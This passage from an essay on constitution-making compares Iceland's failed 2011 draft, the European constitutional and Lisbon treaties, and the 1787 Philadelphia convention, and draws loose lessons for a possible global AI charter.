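Hudson's evidence is mostly that changes followed requests, but the council might have made those changes anyway. The internet proposal, for example, drew on a public report that members could have read for themselves. Hudson concedes that his test can't exclude other causes, but argues that there were few, since parties and interest groups largely ignored the drafting. This seems too strong, because the drafters had the 700-page collection and, by Gylfason's account, advice from many experts.

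Hudson also showed his list to several council members. None identified a false match, though they couldn't recall the exact list themselves and had an interest in appearing responsive.

The figure of 29 counts successful proposals, and there were slightly fewer changes because some proposals asked for the same one. Two people asked for a ban on conscription and two wanted to lower the number of signatures needed for a popular initiative, and the figure includes all four proposals. It also gives every proposal equal weight, so adding a right to internet access counts the same as deleting the words "ever expanding" from a passage on human rights.

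In other ways the method probably understates the public's influence, because it leaves out social media comments and the National Assembly, most of whose conclusions ended up in the draft.

The 311 proposals came from a small and unusual group. Only 204 people submitted proposals, and about three quarters of them were men. The nine most active, all men, wrote 24% of the proposals.

*When public participation matters* instead compares the council's text with drafts that experts had written, and concludes that public involvement made a difference on some important points. This avoids the problem of matching requests to changes. But besides working more openly than the experts, the council was elected and most of its members were not constitutional specialists, so the public's messages may not account for the differences.

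Hudson thinks the drafters listened to the public because they had no parties to answer to and, after the annulment, needed to show that people supported them. He says this idea cannot be tested on one country alone, and his later work, *The impact of public participation in constitution making*, also covers South Africa and Brazil.

### Two parliaments and an advisory vote

Under the 1944 constitution, parliament had to approve an amendment, and the new parliament had to approve the same text after a general election. Referendums had no role in this process, so the council could propose a constitution and the public could endorse it, but only the MPs in both parliaments could enact it.

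The draft reached parliament in July 2011, with the next election due by spring 2013. The governing parties took no position on its content for more than a year. They planned to hold a referendum alongside the presidential election of June 2012 to get a good turnout, but the Independence Party and the agrarian Progressive Party filibustered until it was too late. The vote took place on 20 October instead.

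The ballot asked whether the council's proposals should "form the basis" of a bill for a new constitution. About 67% said yes (Thorarensen's figure of 64% probably includes blank answers). Five further questions covered disputed points, and in these 83% wanted national ownership of natural resources and 67% wanted votes to carry equal weight. Voters disagreed with the council's decision to leave open whether Iceland would keep an established church.

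Turnout was 49%, compared with an average of about 88% in national elections, so roughly a third of the electorate voted yes. The low turnout probably didn't distort the result, since a poll just before the vote found 66% support among citizens in general. But it gave opponents an argument they might not have had if the vote had been held in June.

The referendum's wording was a further problem, because voters had endorsed the draft only as a starting point, so the vote was not quite an exit referendum. Supporters claimed that MPs now had a democratic duty to pass the draft without changing its substance. Thorarensen replies that the constitution protects MPs' freedom to vote as they see fit, which an advisory referendum cannot remove.

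A month after the referendum, parliament asked the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, for an opinion. The relevant parliamentary committee adopted several of the Commission's suggestions. Supporters ran an email campaign, and 32 of the 63 MPs, a bare majority, declared publicly that they wanted the bill passed before the election. The opposition threatened to filibuster the bill again. According to Gylfason, the majority could have cut off debate but was reluctant to do so.

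In March 2013, on the last night before the recess, the MP Margrét Tryggvadóttir tried to attach the whole draft constitution to another bill. Her amendment, *Breytingartillaga við frumvarp til stjórnarskipunarlaga um breytingu á stjórnarskrá lýðveldisins Íslands*, would have replaced that bill's first two articles with a preamble and ten new chapters. At about two in the morning, the speaker put the bill to a vote without first presenting her amendment. Gylfason regards this as a breach of parliamentary procedure.

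Even if the bill had passed that night, it would have needed a second approval from the parliament elected in April. In that election the governing parties fell from 34 seats to 16, while the Independence Party and the Progressives won 19 each, giving them 38 of the 63. These two parties formed a government and did not intend to revive the bill.

If parliament had approved the constitution before the election, the next parliament might have approved it too. The parties hardly mentioned it during the campaign, and they would have found a bill halfway to adoption harder to avoid. The Progressives had also supported a new constitution before turning against this one. But they won the election by promising relief on household debt, and it is hard to see why they would have risked their new coalition for a text that their larger partner had opposed from the start.

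### Who killed it?

In *Putsch* (Verfassungsblog, 2013), Gylfason argues that politicians killed a constitution the people had approved. In his account, some thought that only they had the right to revise the constitution. MPs from rural areas, where a seat takes far fewer votes than in Reykjavík, stood to lose under equal voting. Others feared more referendums and freedom of information. Vessel owners, whose privileges the draft threatened, also had influence, and rural politicians thought it "suicide" to oppose the owners.

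The obstruction in parliament is documented, but Gylfason's evidence on the vessel owners is thinner. He infers that they must have been generous to politicians because the banks had been, and he cites no payments. The nordics.info account also mentions rumours of lobbying by powerful groups, but adds that parliament never openly debated the individual articles, which would have shown who objected to what. The motives Gylfason describes are plausible, and some are nearly certain, since few MPs welcome a system that would cost them their seats. However, he is also a member of the council and is defending its work.

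Thorarensen thinks the design was bound to fail because its enthusiasts treated the constitution as non-political and kept out the parties, which would have to take a position before anything could become law. She values the public's part in preparing the draft but distinguishes it from adopting one. She considers the council's text a great achievement by people with little legislative experience, but thinks it still needed a thorough review in parliament. The Venice Commission and many Icelandic scholars found the proposed institutions complex and inconsistent. Parliament wasted the year it could have spent fixing the draft and then had about four months, which she calls wholly unrealistic.

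Gylfason answers that most of the academic critics spoke up only after the referendum and had ignored an earlier invitation to join the debate. He also reports that Jon Elster, the main advocate of closed drafting, publicly praised the bill and the way the council wrote it. Even so, the criticism seems to have mattered, because it made some MPs who had supported the draft more doubtful.

The two accounts are more compatible than their tone suggests. Gylfason writes that well-connected council members had warned all along that support in parliament was weak, and that the bill would have lost a secret ballot. If so, many of the 32 pledges came from people who did not really want the bill, which is close to Thorarensen's point. Hudson similarly says in an interview for Policy & Internet's *Can “We the People” really help draft a national constitution?* that the draft had "too few friends in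 parliament", and that a large party might have saved it by adopting it as its own. He adds that legislators felt less pressure because nearly five years had passed since the crash and the economy was recovering.

Thorarensen's argument is harder to apply to the Independence Party, which had opposed the assembly before anyone was elected to it. Inviting the party to help with the drafting might have won its votes, but would probably have meant giving up equal voting or national ownership of resources, the two reforms the National Assembly had most wanted. Her case is stronger for the Social Democrats and the Left-Greens, who started the process and then let a year go by, though no veto from their opponents forced them to.

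The council's isolation therefore left the drafters free to listen to the public during drafting, but later left nobody in parliament with a stake in defending their text. Chile's convention also had many members without parties, but its text went straight to voters in a binding referendum. In Iceland, popular support could only put pressure on MPs, and by 2013 that pressure was weak.

### Reform attempts since 2013

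One constitutional change did pass both parliaments in 2013, a temporary exception to the two-parliament rule. It allowed an amendment without an intervening election if two thirds of MPs approved it and so did a referendum, with yes votes from at least 40% of the electorate. With 67% in favour, a turnout of 60% would be enough; the 80% turnout that Gylfason objected to is needed only if the vote is almost evenly split. The 2012 result would still have fallen short, because only a third of the electorate voted yes.

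The new government went back to negotiation between parties. In November 2013 the prime minister appointed a committee with the agreement of every party in parliament. Four members came from the governing parties and four from the opposition, according to the first report of the committee, Stjórnarskrárnefnd. This was the reverse of the council's design. After about three years of work, the committee produced three limited amendment bills. The governing parties could not pass them alone, because they had 38 seats and the new route required 42. In the spring of 2016 a corruption scandal forced the prime minister to resign. Demands for a new constitution revived, which made the smaller changes less attractive, and an attempt to push them through parliament failed.

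Katrín Jakobsdóttir, who became prime minister in 2017, planned to revise the constitution in stages over seven years. Her government consulted the public through a deliberative poll, in which a sample of citizens discuss the issues before giving their views. Participants still broadly supported the 2011 draft but disagreed with it on some points. In 2019 the government published a draft amendment, *Frumvarp til stjórnarskipunarlaga um breytingu á stjórnarskrá lýðveldisins Íslands (2019)*, which included the council's most contested idea, that natural resources belong to the nation and nobody can acquire them permanently. By 2024, neither this amendment nor any other under the plan had been adopted.

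Public support was never the missing ingredient. In January 2017, 58% of Icelanders still favoured the 2011 draft and 66% wanted some constitutional reform.

The 1944 constitution remains in force in 2026. The governing coalition holds 36 of the 63 seats in parliament, according to The Rio Times' *Iceland Politics Explained, Who Holds Power in 2026* (2026), enough to give a constitutional amendment its first approval under the ordinary rule. The main bills in the winter programme its leaders presented in September, as listed by Sigurbjörnsdóttir and Sæberg (2026) in *Þingmálaskrá vetrarins*, include a social media ban and criminal procedure but no constitutional amendment. Some change may come through election law instead. Iceland Review's *Election Reform Would Create 27 Adjustment Seats* (2026) reports that a justice ministry working group wants 27 of the 63 seats to be adjustment seats,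 which bring each party's total closer to its share of the national vote. This would leave the constitution unchanged, but Article 31 requires two thirds of the votes in parliament for any change to the way seats are allocated, so the coalition would probably need support from the opposition.

Joining the European Union might have forced Iceland to address constitutional change. In April, at the request of parliament's foreign affairs committee, legal scholars examined whether membership would require constitutional changes, and at what stage, in Lagastofnun's *Álitsgerð um nauðsyn stjórnarskrárbreytinga* (2026). On 29 August, 52.8% of voters rejected new accession talks. *Iceland and EU Accession Referendum* (Mendez Pinedo, 2026) interprets the result as support for a status quo that works well.

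That referendum was also advisory, but the official voter booklet noted that the government intended to follow the result. Hjörtur Hjartarson, a campaigner for the 2011 draft, argues in Skessuhorn's *Virðir Alþingi úrslit þjóðaratkvæðagreiðslunnar 29. ágúst?* that the booklet needed this promise only because parliament did not respect the result of the October 2012 vote. By his count, parliament has called five referendums on its own initiative and respected the outcome of the other four.

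## The European constitutional treaty

The European Union's constitutional treaty is the closest precedent for a global AI charter, because the parties were states and the text needed the consent of all 25. Ten of them also planned referendums, whereas Chile and Iceland each had only one electorate to persuade. All 25 governments signed the treaty in October 2004, but seven months later French and Dutch voters rejected it within three days of each other.

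In 2001 the EU had 15 members and four main treaties, which governments had amended many times. It was about to admit ten or more countries, mostly from central and eastern Europe, and many people feared that its institutions would stop working. The national leaders, who meet as the European Council, had last changed the treaties in a bad-tempered session at Nice in December 2000. A year later, at Laeken in Belgium, they asked a convention to prepare the next change.

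### How a list of questions became a constitution

The mandate was the European Council's *Laeken Declaration on the future of the European Union* (2001). In it, the leaders admitted that citizens found the EU unwieldy and felt that politicians made too many deals out of public view. They posed more than fifty questions, including which powers belonged in Brussels and how to involve national parliaments.

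One group of questions was about the treaties themselves. The leaders asked whether the EU could simplify them without changing their content, and whether to separate a basic treaty from the other provisions, perhaps with different procedures for amending and ratifying each. They asked only at the end whether this might lead "in the long run" to a constitutional text. Even that question was a compromise. Dawn's *EU ushers debate of institutional reforms* reported that earlier drafts with more leading questions had upset Britain and Sweden, while Belgium, which chaired the meeting, had hoped for something more federal.

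The convention's final document could either list options, with the support for each, or give recommendations if the members reached consensus. An intergovernmental conference, the meeting of governments that negotiates treaty changes, would then make the decisions.

The leaders chose Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, a former French president, as chairman. At the opening session in February 2002, he told the members that a single proposal would carry far more weight than a list of options, and he suggested calling the proposal a constitutional treaty. Sixteen months later, the members produced one text to replace the existing treaties.

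The European constitutional treaty was only a mild case of scope creep. Its aim grew from tidying up treaties to founding a political order, but the mandate had raised the possibility of a constitution, and the governments that wrote the mandate accepted the draft as a basis for negotiation. The draft also added little to the EU's powers. Moravcsik (2005), in *Europe without Illusions*, says that the convention spent two days of its 18 months on extending them.

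### Consensus without votes

The convention had 105 members: a chairman, two vice-chairmen, 15 representatives of governments, 30 members of national parliaments, 16 members of the European Parliament, two representatives of the European Commission (the EU's executive), and three people from each of the 13 countries that had applied to join. Smyth, in *French and Dutch No votes dashed hopes for treaty*, counts 72 directly elected members, more than two thirds of the total.

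The convention's members never voted. The Praesidium, made up of the three chairmen and nine others, drafted articles and presented them to the full convention. Members proposed amendments and debated in public. The Praesidium then decided privately which changes to make, and when Giscard judged the remaining opposition small enough, he declared a consensus.

The Convention had a reason to avoid voting, because Luxembourg's government and parliament sent as many members as Germany's, and a majority of members might have represented a small minority of Europeans. But consensus gave the chairman great control, because only he could declare that it had been reached. The Praesidium also published its articles on the EU's institutions, the most contested part, in April 2003, about two months before the draft was due, which left little time to organise an alternative. Gisela Stuart, a British Labour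 MP who sat on the Praesidium, complained afterwards that consensus had meant agreement among the people who were thought to matter. A handful of Eurosceptic members attached a minority report.

The European convention had no fixed blocking minority like Chile's, where any 52 delegates could block an article, but any government could threaten to use its veto at the conference that followed. The French and German foreign ministers sat as members from late 2002, and the other members had good reason to listen to them.

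Excluding the applicant countries from the convention's consensus only postponed the argument until they could veto the result. Under the mandate, they could take part in the convention but could not prevent a consensus among the existing members. At the intergovernmental conference, which opened in October 2003, they negotiated as equals. Poland joined Spain in refusing to give up the generous voting weights that both had won at Nice, and the December summit broke down. The governments settled only in June 2004, after a change of government in Spain. The convention had proposed that most EU laws should need the support of half the states, representing 60% of the population. The final text raised this to 55% of states and 65% of the population.

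The rest of the convention's draft remained largely unchanged, and the process succeeded in getting governments to agree. But the convention's members had written for governments and parliaments. After the convention ended, Tony Blair promised a British referendum in April 2004, and President Jacques Chirac promised a French one that July. Until then, it was reasonable to expect most of the ratifiers to be legislators from the same parties as the drafters.

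### Why old articles became a target

The final text had four parts. Part I covered the EU's values, powers and institutions, and Part II contained a charter of fundamental rights. Part III covered the EU's policies, from the internal market to foreign affairs, and Part IV set out the rules for revision. Part III had 322 of the 448 articles. Lawyers from the EU institutions had adapted most of it from the existing treaties, and the convention debated it little.

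A document that replaced the old treaties had to include their policy provisions, since otherwise the EU would have lost its legal basis for running farm subsidies or policing mergers. Giscard was still explaining the need for Part III in a 2008 interview listed in CVCE's *The Constitutional Treaty of 29 October 2004*, an online archive. About 90% of the whole text came from earlier treaties, according to Toops, in *Why is there No EU Constitution?*

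France had been bound by many of these rules for decades, including the free movement of capital and limits on state aid to companies. Yet the referendum on the constitution presented them to voters as though they were new. Opponents on the French left argued that the treaty would entrench "ultra-liberalism", meaning free-market economics, in Europe's basic law. But a No vote could not remove any of these rules, because the existing treaties already contained them and would stay in force.

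Supporters could reply that the unpopular rules were already law. This was accurate but made a poor slogan, because it meant conceding that the rules were in the text and reminding people that nobody had asked them about most of them before. Opponents could add that a constitution would make the rules permanent. This argument was legally weak, since changing the old treaties also required every government to agree, but the word "constitution" made it sound plausible.

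The leaders at Laeken had asked about one way round the problem, which was to separate a basic treaty from the other provisions. Governments could then have put the institutions and rights to the voters and left the policies in the existing treaties. This might have won some votes, but it probably would not have saved the Yes campaign, because French opponents also attacked the Bolkestein directive, a proposed EU law to open up trade in services that was not part of the constitution. The Robert Schuman Foundation's *29th May 2005, a devastated landscape* describes a campaign in which the directive, Chinese textiles and companies moving abroad were all part of the argument about economic liberalism.

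### Twenty-five ratifications

Every member state had to ratify the treaty. Many treaties take effect before all their signatories have ratified, but this one would have repealed earlier treaties among all 25 states, and no state could lose its rights under those treaties without consenting. Each state used its own ratification procedure, usually a parliamentary vote. In early 2005, Eurobarometer, the European Commission's polling service, reported that ten states planned referendums. The constitution was due to enter into force on 1 November 2006 if all 25 states had ratified it by then.

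Unanimity is hard to achieve, even for a popular text. If each of the ten referendums had an independent 90% chance of success, the chance of winning all ten would be about 35% (0.9¹⁰). In practice the results affect one another, so the order of voting also matters.

In a declaration attached to the treaty, the governments agreed to discuss the situation if, after two years, four fifths of the states had ratified and others had "encountered difficulties". The declaration gave them no way to go ahead without a holdout. Alain Lamassoure, a French member of the convention, later named unanimous ratification as one of the convention's two main failures, according to CVCE's summary of his interview.

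Four of the ten referendums took place, all in 2005:

| Country | Date | Yes | No | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 20 February | 76.7% | 17.2% | 42.3% |
| France | 29 May | 45.3% | 54.7% | 69.3% |
| Netherlands | 1 June | 38.4% | 61.6% | 62.8% |
| Luxembourg | 10 July | 56.5% | 43.5% | about 90% (compulsory) |

The Spanish figures exclude blank votes. Torreblanca (2005) thought Spain's low turnout defeated the government's hope of spreading enthusiasm to other countries. The Dutch vote was advisory, but the government had promised to respect the result if turnout exceeded 30% (Miller 2005, *The Future of the European Constitution*).

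Across the four countries, about 26.7 million people voted Yes and 22.7 million voted No. Counted as a single electorate, they would have approved the text with 54% of the vote. The parties to the treaty were states, and each had to ratify it, so the two refusals were enough to block it.

Leaders disagreed about what to do next. The Latvian parliament ratified the treaty the day after the Dutch vote, by 71 votes to 5, and Chirac and the German chancellor, Gerhard Schröder, urged the others to carry on. Britain suspended its bill on 6 June. Later that month the European Council announced a period of reflection, and the other six referendums never took place. Sixteen of the 25 member states approved the treaty, by parliamentary vote or referendum, though the German and Slovak presidents never signed the ratifications. Bulgaria and Romania, which joined in 2007, had accepted it in their accession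 treaty, so supporters could count 18 states out of 27, which was still short of four fifths.

### What voters told the pollsters

The best evidence on French voters' motives is Eurobarometer's *La Constitution européenne* (2005), a telephone survey of 2,015 people in the two days after the vote. Its Dutch counterpart, Eurobarometer's *The European Constitution* (2005), covered 2,000. Both asked No voters for all their reasons, so people could give several. These were the most common answers:

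| French No voters | Share | Dutch No voters | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad for jobs in France | 31% | Lack of information | 32% |
| Weak economy, high unemployment | 26% | Loss of national sovereignty | 19% |
| Too liberal economically | 19% | Opposition to the government or parties | 14% |
| Opposition to the president, government or parties | 18% | Europe is too expensive | 13% |
| Not enough "social Europe" | 16% | Against European integration | 8% |
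| Too complex | 12% | Bad for Dutch jobs | 7% |

Few No voters wanted to leave the EU. In France, 83% of them thought membership was good for the country, as did 78% in the Netherlands. Two thirds of French No voters agreed that a constitution was essential for further European integration.

The reasons French No voters gave depended partly on how pollsters asked. Eurobarometer let people answer in their own words, and only 6% mentioned Turkey's possible membership. A TNS Sofres poll let respondents pick from a list of reasons, and 18% chose Turkey (Austin, Annan and colleagues, *Reform in Europe after the 2005 Referendums*, 2005). The share objecting to economic liberalism was also higher in the TNS Sofres poll, at 34% compared with 19%. A list helps people recall their reasons, but it may also lead them to choose reasons they never had.

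### Domestic anger or the treaty itself?

Austin and colleagues attribute the French No vote mainly to an unpopular government at a time when unemployment was about 11%. Between 67% and 75% of the French had disapproved of the prime minister, Jean-Pierre Raffarin, over the previous year. Schwarzer (2005) also blames dissatisfaction with domestic policy, along with conflicting ideas about what the EU should become. When Eurobarometer asked French No voters which one factor decided their vote, 47% chose the economic and social situation in France and only 20% chose their opinion of the constitution.

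These figures may understate how much the treaty mattered to voters, because the division between domestic and European reasons is less clear than it seems. The most common reason French No voters gave was that the constitution would lead to job losses in France, which is a belief about the treaty's effects, even if it was mistaken. Yes voters paid no more attention to the text than No voters did, and 16% of Yes voters in France said it had decided their vote. The European Commission's *Lessons from Spain* (2005) reports that about one in four Yes voters there gave a good opinion of the text as their reason, while the leading motive was support for the EU in general.

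A desire to punish the government also cannot explain the 43.5% No vote in Luxembourg, where the popular prime minister, Jean-Claude Juncker, had said he would resign if he lost the referendum.

In France, the left's objections to the treaty's substance did the most damage to it. The Socialist Party's members had backed the treaty by 58% to 42% in an internal vote in December 2004, but prominent Socialists campaigned against it. In the referendum, 61% of the party's sympathisers and 76% of manual workers voted No. The far right and far left would have voted No in any case, but they were too few to win alone. Part III helped the Socialist opponents by giving them specific articles to quote.

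Many No voters also thought rejection would lead to something better. Robert Schuman Foundation analysts cite an Ipsos poll in which 39% of French No voters expected a renegotiated constitution. Two weeks before the vote, Juncker, then chairing the European Council, had ruled out renegotiation. Like the Chileans who rejected the 2022 draft, these voters were comparing the text with a future one they hoped for. Few people defended the actual fallback, the Nice rules.

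Lack of information helps explain the Dutch result more than the French one. Two thirds of the Dutch said the debate had begun too late, and only 41% felt they had known enough to decide. The government had budgeted little for its campaign, then added 3.5 million euros ten days before the vote. Some of its supporters invoked war and the Holocaust, which seems to have offended people. In France, 70% of those who voted felt well informed, with no real difference between Yes and No voters.

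The mandate required the drafters to debate in public and publish every official document, and it created a forum for civil society, but few citizens took notice. Wallace (2005), in *European Union*, blamed a model that predated the convention, in which elites integrated Europe and the public went along with it. He thought that this model had broken down and that further major reforms were unlikely to be acceptable without referendums.

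### An unnecessary quarrel?

The political scientist Andrew Moravcsik thinks the drafters' mistake was to seek public enthusiasm. He argues that the reforms were modest and popular. About 70% of Europeans, for instance, liked the idea of an EU foreign minister. In his view, governments could have made many of the reforms one at a time. But leaders presented them as a founding moment, which started a fight over symbols that nationalists and populists were better equipped for and bound to win.

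Moravcsik (2006), in *What Can We Learn from the Collapse of the European Constitutional Project?*, sets out the theory he thinks the leaders were relying on. More chances to take part would make more citizens take part, those citizens would deliberate in an informed way, and deliberation would produce trust. He rejects each link:

- Taking part costs time, and the EU mostly handles things people rarely think about. Of the 14 issues that Europeans ranked as most important to their countries, he finds only one, the environment at number twelve, where the EU clearly leads.
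- People who do vote without much interest in the subject import other concerns. The French and Dutch campaigns dwelt on immigration, welfare cuts and globalisation.
- Voters tend to trust courts, police and armies more than parliaments and parties, so making an institution more political may make it less popular.

Some evidence supports his view that the label caused trouble. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Spanish Ratification Monitor* reports that Spain, which had never held a referendum on an EU treaty, held one partly because the new text was called a constitution. A label that leads to a referendum adds a point at which the treaty can fail, whatever voters think of the word.

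The magazine *Prospect* published several replies alongside his 2005 essay. The political philosopher Larry Siedentop accepted that quiet reform had served the EU well for three decades. But he argued that since the late 1980s, the single currency, enlargement and growing regulation had together given people the impression that they were losing power, though each step had looked small. He saw the referendums as a way for voters to reassert control over politicians who had given too much away. Kalypso Nicolaïdis, a scholar of European politics, grants in *The struggle for EUrope* that the EU may be as democratic as many of its members. She objects that citizens do not see it that way, and she regards democracy as a contract that depends on their acceptance.

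Rabkin (2006), in *Reaction for Notre Europe to Andrew Moravcsik's article*, agrees with Moravcsik that more participation is no cure and that people would argue less about the EU if they noticed it less. But he doubts that cutting the treaty into pieces called "adjustments" would make Europe stable. Crooked Timber's *European politics* (2005) notes that the European Parliament had gained a lot of power while its voters still used European elections to reward or punish national governments.

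Moravcsik is persuasive about why the convention failed to engage the public, but less so when he says that the campaigns raised no serious objection to the treaty's substance. The French left objected to economic rules that were in the text. He thought nothing was at stake because those rules were old, but voters who disliked them had never had a better chance to say so. His point about trust is also weaker than he suggests. People may trust courts partly because elected legislators write the laws that judges apply, and a constitution decides who writes the laws.

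### The Lisbon Treaty

The governments soon tested Moravcsik's advice. In the first half of 2007, when Germany chaired the Council, German officials met secretly with counterparts from other states to agree on what Smyth calls a "simplified treaty". That June the leaders announced that they had abandoned the constitutional concept, and they gave a new intergovernmental conference detailed instructions. The conference worked without a convention and finished in months. The leaders signed the resulting treaty in Lisbon on 13 December 2007.

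The Lisbon Treaty kept most of the constitution's reforms. It created a long-term president of the European Council, brought in the new voting rule from 2014, and gave the European Parliament and national parliaments more say. It also made the charter of rights binding by cross-reference. Jacques Delors, a former president of the Commission, said in 2009 that most of the constitutional treaty had survived, and that he felt little nostalgia for a constitutional approach that provoked as much opposition as support.

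The Lisbon Treaty dropped the word "constitution" and the articles on the EU's flag, anthem and motto, and renamed the foreign minister the "High Representative". At the request of France's new president, Nicolas Sarkozy, it also removed the phrase about free and undistorted competition from the list of the EU's objectives, though a protocol kept the principle and the detailed competition rules stayed in force.

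The biggest change was in form. The constitution would have replaced the old treaties with one document, while the Lisbon Treaty amended them. Much of the new treaty consisted of instructions to delete one phrase and insert another, which readers could follow only with the old texts beside them. The leaders had therefore given up the aim they set at Laeken, a simpler text that citizens could read. The policy articles of Part III stayed in an ordinary treaty, so opponents could not campaign against them as if they were new.

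This made it easier to avoid referendums. France and the Netherlands ratified through their parliaments. The Dutch Council of State, the government's legal adviser, had said the new treaty lacked the constitutional character that might justify a referendum. The British government made the same argument and dropped its promise of a referendum. Only Ireland held one, because its courts require the people's approval for treaties that change the essential scope of the EU.

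On 12 June 2008 Irish voters rejected the Lisbon Treaty by 53.4% to 46.6%, on a turnout of 53%. In the Commission's survey, the most common reason No voters gave, cited by 22%, was that they did not know enough about it. The treaty had dropped the constitutional label and symbols but still lost in the only country that held a referendum on it, which counts against the idea that they were the main problem in 2005. Quiet reform seems to have worked largely because the other governments did not hold referendums.

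The other states ratified anyway, which left Ireland as the last holdout apart from some delayed signatures. In response, the European Council promised that every state would keep its own member of the Commission, an arrangement the treaty would have allowed governments to end. It also gave legal guarantees on Irish taxation, military neutrality and abortion. The text of the treaty did not change. On 2 October 2009 the Irish approved it by 67% to 33%, with turnout up to 59%. Higher turnout alone cannot explain the result, because the number of No votes fell by more than a quarter of a million. The guarantees probably changed some minds, and so probably did the financial crisis, which had hit Ireland hard since the first vote and made isolation look dangerous. The treaty entered into force on 1 December 2009.

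In June 2005, before the Lisbon Treaty was drafted, Liam Fox, the British Conservatives' foreign affairs spokesman, said that bringing in any part of the constitution by the back door would treat the public with contempt. Giscard gave critics further support in 2007, when he wrote that the new treaty contained the same tools as the old one, rearranged in the toolbox. Critics of the second Irish vote said that governments accepted a referendum result only when they liked it.

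The defence is stronger in some countries than in others. Before his election in 2007, Sarkozy told French voters that he would send a slimmer treaty to parliament, so they had some say. Irish voters got concessions on issues that had worried many of them, and then a free vote. The British government did not keep its manifesto promise of a referendum. In 2011 the British parliament passed a law requiring a referendum before any new treaty could transfer further powers to the EU, and in 2016 the British voted to leave it. Immigration and much else contributed to that vote, so the effect of the missing referendum is impossible to measure.

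## The American convention of 1787

The European constitution failed because two states out of 25 refused it. The American delegates who met in Philadelphia in 1787 faced a similar rule, since all thirteen states had to agree to any change in their union. They dropped the rule, ignored most of their instructions and wrote in secret. Their constitution took effect in 1789 and is still in force, and some proposals for governing AI take the convention as a model.

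The union's existing agreement was the Articles of Confederation, in force since 1781. It gave each state one vote in a single-chamber Congress that could not levy taxes. An amendment needed the approval of Congress and then of every state legislature, and none ever passed. Rhode Island blocked a proposed import duty in 1782, and New York blocked another in 1786.

### A mandate to revise

On 21 February 1787, Congress called a convention for "the sole and express purpose of revising the Articles of Confederation". Any changes would need the approval of Congress and the states (*Resolution of Congress*, The Founders' Constitution). Within a week of starting, the delegates had voted for a new national government with its own legislature, executive and courts.

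This was scope creep on a larger scale than in the European convention, whose mandate had at least mentioned a constitution. The delegates had some excuse. Six states had begun choosing delegates before Congress narrowed the purpose, according to Teaching American History's *The Two Authorizations of the Constitutional Convention*. In its resolution, Congress also asked for a system adequate to the needs of government, and James Madison, a Virginia delegate, argued in *The Federalist* No. 40 that this aim mattered more than the instruction to revise. He added that people should ask "whether the advice be good", whoever gave it. Nyberg (2026), in *Who Authorizes the Authorizers*, objects that this replaces a question of procedure with one of merit.

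The historian Jack Rakove offers a better defence in *The Super-Legality of the Constitution*, a reply to the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman, who calls the whole enterprise illegal. Rakove points out that the convention could only make proposals. State legislatures had elected every delegate, Congress sent the text on to the states, and every legislature except Rhode Island's called a convention to consider it. The bodies whose instructions the delegates had ignored could have stopped them and chose not to. However, Nyberg notes that supporters pressed Congress to forward the text without examining it paragraph by paragraph, so Congress's consent was fairly weak.

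### Behind closed doors

The convention opened on 25 May and adopted its secrecy rule four days later. Members could not publish or share anything said in the room without permission. Only members could read the official journal, and they needed permission to copy from it.

Other rules made it easier to change sides. Madison's notes in Teaching American History's *The Rules of the Convention* show that the delegates rejected a proposal to let any member demand a record of how each person voted. Rufus King of Massachusetts said that opinions would change often and fill the minutes with contradictions. George Mason of Virginia added that a record would make people reluctant to change their minds and give opponents something to use against them later. The delegates also allowed themselves to reopen settled questions. Chile's convention, by contrast, broadcast its sessions and did not let delegates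 reopen an article once it had passed.

Each state had one vote, whatever its population, and a simple majority of states decided. Some Pennsylvania delegates had wanted the large states to refuse the small ones an equal vote. The Virginians stopped them because they expected the small states to be easier to persuade once the talks were under way.

### How the small states got their Senate

That expectation was wrong. Madison wanted to allocate seats in both houses of the new legislature by population, but the small states wanted to keep their equal vote. Roger Sherman of Connecticut proposed allocating seats by population in one house (later the House of Representatives) and giving each state an equal vote in the other (later the Senate). His proposal lost by six states to five in June.

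On 2 July another vote on an equal Senate ended in a tie, partly by chance. The Christian Science Monitor's *Constitutional Journal* explains that two of Georgia's delegates were away, one preparing to fight a duel, and the other two split. Only one Maryland delegate was present, and he voted yes. If every delegate had been present, the small states might well have lost.

The convention then gave the question to a committee with one member from each state. Hugh Williamson of North Carolina hoped that a smaller group would discuss it "with more coolness", according to the notes in Teaching American History's *CC Day 33*. James Wilson of Pennsylvania objected that this gave the states equal weight, which was the principle in dispute. In return, the committee offered the large states a rule that bills on taxes and spending would start in the House and that the Senate could not amend them. The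 convention passed the package on 16 July.

| State | Equal Senate vote, 2 July | Whole package, 16 July |
|---|---|---|
| Connecticut, New Jersey, Delaware, Maryland | Yes | Yes |
| New York | Yes | Absent |
| North Carolina | No | Yes |
| Massachusetts | No | Split |
| Georgia | Split | No |
| Pennsylvania, Virginia, South Carolina | No | No |
| Result | 5–5 | 5–4 |

Massachusetts split because Elbridge Gerry and Caleb Strong voted yes while King and Nathaniel Gorham voted no. Gerry still liked the idea of a Senate based on population. But he had said two days earlier, as the National Park Service's *July 14, 1787* recounts, that the small states would never accept it, and Strong thought the compromise was the only way forward. If either Gerry or Strong had voted no, the package would have failed on a tie.

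North Carolina changed its vote for a different reason. Pope and Treier (2011), in *Reconsidering the Great Compromise at the Federal Convention of 1787*, analysed the convention's votes and found that Massachusetts behaved as if its delegates had moderated their views, while North Carolina did not. They link North Carolina's vote to the bargain over slavery, which counted three fifths of enslaved people when allocating House seats and tied those seats to direct taxes. These two states' votes saved the compromise, and Massachusetts's seems to have come from persuasion or resignation and North Carolina's from a trade. Elster's theory predicts both kinds of change when delegates meet behind closed doors.

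The large states nearly refused to accept the result. Edmund Randolph of Virginia asked the convention to adjourn to give time to think. William Paterson of New Jersey answered that the delegates might as well lift the secrecy rule, consult their constituents and go home for good. The next morning, according to Teaching American History's *CC Day 43*, members from the large states met and could not agree on what to do. Some wanted to send the states a rival plan, while others were ready to give way. Delegates from the small states also attended and saw that the large states would not unite against them.

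Proposals to strengthen the national government were no more likely to pass after the Great Compromise, which gave the states equal votes in the Senate, than before it. *The Effects of the Great Compromise on the Constitutional Convention of 1787* (Dougherty and Hitefield, 2023) examined 168 votes to strengthen or weaken that government. Historians have often written that the small states came to support a strong national government after the compromise, but the study found that only two became more favourable. Southern and large states became more willing to weaken it. Delegates also changed their minds about particular powers as their interests changed. Virginia opposed giving the House sole control over money bills when it expected a Senate based on population, but supported it once the states had equal votes in the Senate.

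The compromise probably mattered more at ratification. The four states that voted yes both times all ratified by more than three to one, and Delaware and New Jersey did so unanimously. They also had other reasons to ratify, since small states with little foreign trade wanted Congress to take over the import duties that their neighbours collected.

### Madison and Jefferson on secrecy

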